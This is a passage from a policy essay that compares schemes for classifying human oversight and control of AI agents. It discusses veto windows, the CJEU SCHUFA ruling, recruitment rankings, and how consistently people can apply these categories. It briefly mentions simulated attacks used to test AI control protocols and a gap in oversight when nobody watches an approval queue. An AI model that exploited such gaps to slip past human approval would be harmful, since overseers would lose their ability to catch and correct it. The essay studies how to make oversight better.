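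Speed also complicates classification. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car brakes in an emergency too fast for its driver to intervene. The driver is not meaningfully supervising the braking live, but someone who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has an anticipatory role. Similarly, a clerk could use a ten-minute veto window but not a one-second one, even if the software worked identically. Baum and Laux give no minimum, so two companies might classify a 30-second window differently.

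A court can also draw the boundary differently from the company, which can change who has a legal duty. The German credit agency SCHUFA produced scores that lenders used to decide whether to grant credit. In a 2023 ruling that Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on it. This brings the agency's own work under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the agency could argue that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

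The same reasoning might apply to recruitment agents. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, keeps people involved at shortlisting and final selection. Its agents provide matching scores and explain their rankings, which recruiters can override. If an employer using a similar product nearly always followed the ranking, a court might treat the ranking as the decision, even though a recruiter formally made the selection. The vendor might then have duties it had assumed were only the employer's.

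The boundary also affects what a company tests before release. IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, recommends checking that the safety controls and human approvals work, for instance by attempting forbidden actions. If the invoice company drew the boundary around the agent alone, it might test whether the agent resists a malicious email but not whether the manager would notice the resulting request.

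The schemes classify simulated attacks differently. Manheim and Homewood class them as oversight, although AI control researchers use them to test their protocols, and the IAPS guide puts such tests under control. This disagreement matters less than leaving the tests out, because a company would run the same test under either label. The taxonomy by Baum and Laux covers only systems in operation, so a company that used it as a checklist would not notice that it had skipped testing before release.

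### Whether people can apply the schemes consistently

Two people might well fill in the table differently. The papers by Baum and Laux and by Manheim and Homewood give definitions and examples, but neither reports a test in which people separately classified the same measures.

Manheim and Homewood place anomaly detection in two classes. In their main text, they call it preventative oversight because it alerts a person who can intervene, but in a table of methods they list it beside logging as part of a review after the fact. Both classifications can be right, since software can search for anomalies in live activity or in old records.

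It is harder to explain why the paper lists access restrictions as an example of internal governance after operation, but lists sandboxes and rule-based limits, which also restrict what a system can reach or do, as technical control before operation. Readers could cite the same paper to classify a limit on the invoice agent's access as either control or oversight.

IMDA's framework covers human approval in three places: as one of an agent's "controls", as human oversight, and, in a case study, as a way to bound risks upfront. The case study describes OCBC, a Singapore bank whose agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. People review the work at critical points and approve the final memo. A company looking for advice on approvals would need to read all three parts.

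The distinction between a gate and a switch is probably easier to apply consistently, because it depends on a fact about the software. Two engineers only need to check whether a payment goes ahead if the clerk does nothing. They would find it harder to agree on whether the clerk is prepared well enough to count as an overseer.

A proper test would need far more than eight measures. If two people used two categories equally often, Cohen's kappa would be 0.5 if they disagreed on two of the eight measures and 0.25 if they disagreed on three. Researchers could take a hundred measures from real products and have vendors, auditors and regulators classify them separately.

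Those people would also need better information than companies usually publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations and effects on society. Such an index can establish what a developer has disclosed, but not whether undisclosed measures exist or whether disclosed ones work.

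Classification often depends on details that are missing from public documents. A company may promise on its product page that users "stay in control" of purchases without stating whether an unanswered request cancels the purchase or lets it through. Many of the documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined had gaps like this.

Official mappings between frameworks could help, but IMDA's framework has no section matching its four dimensions to the AI Act. In 2023, Singapore and the United States published a mapping between AI Verify, Singapore's AI testing framework, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but it predates Singapore's guidance on agents. Baum and colleagues' matching of anticipatory oversight to Article 14 is more relevant, but it is unofficial and comes from proponents of the approach.

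In the meantime, a company can record the facts the categories depend on. For the veto window, the invoice company could write that a payment goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk cancels it, that the finance manager can change the delay, and that nobody watches the queue at lunch. An auditor could then classify the window under any of the five schemes, and would also see that a fraudulent invoice is more likely to be paid if it arrives at lunch.
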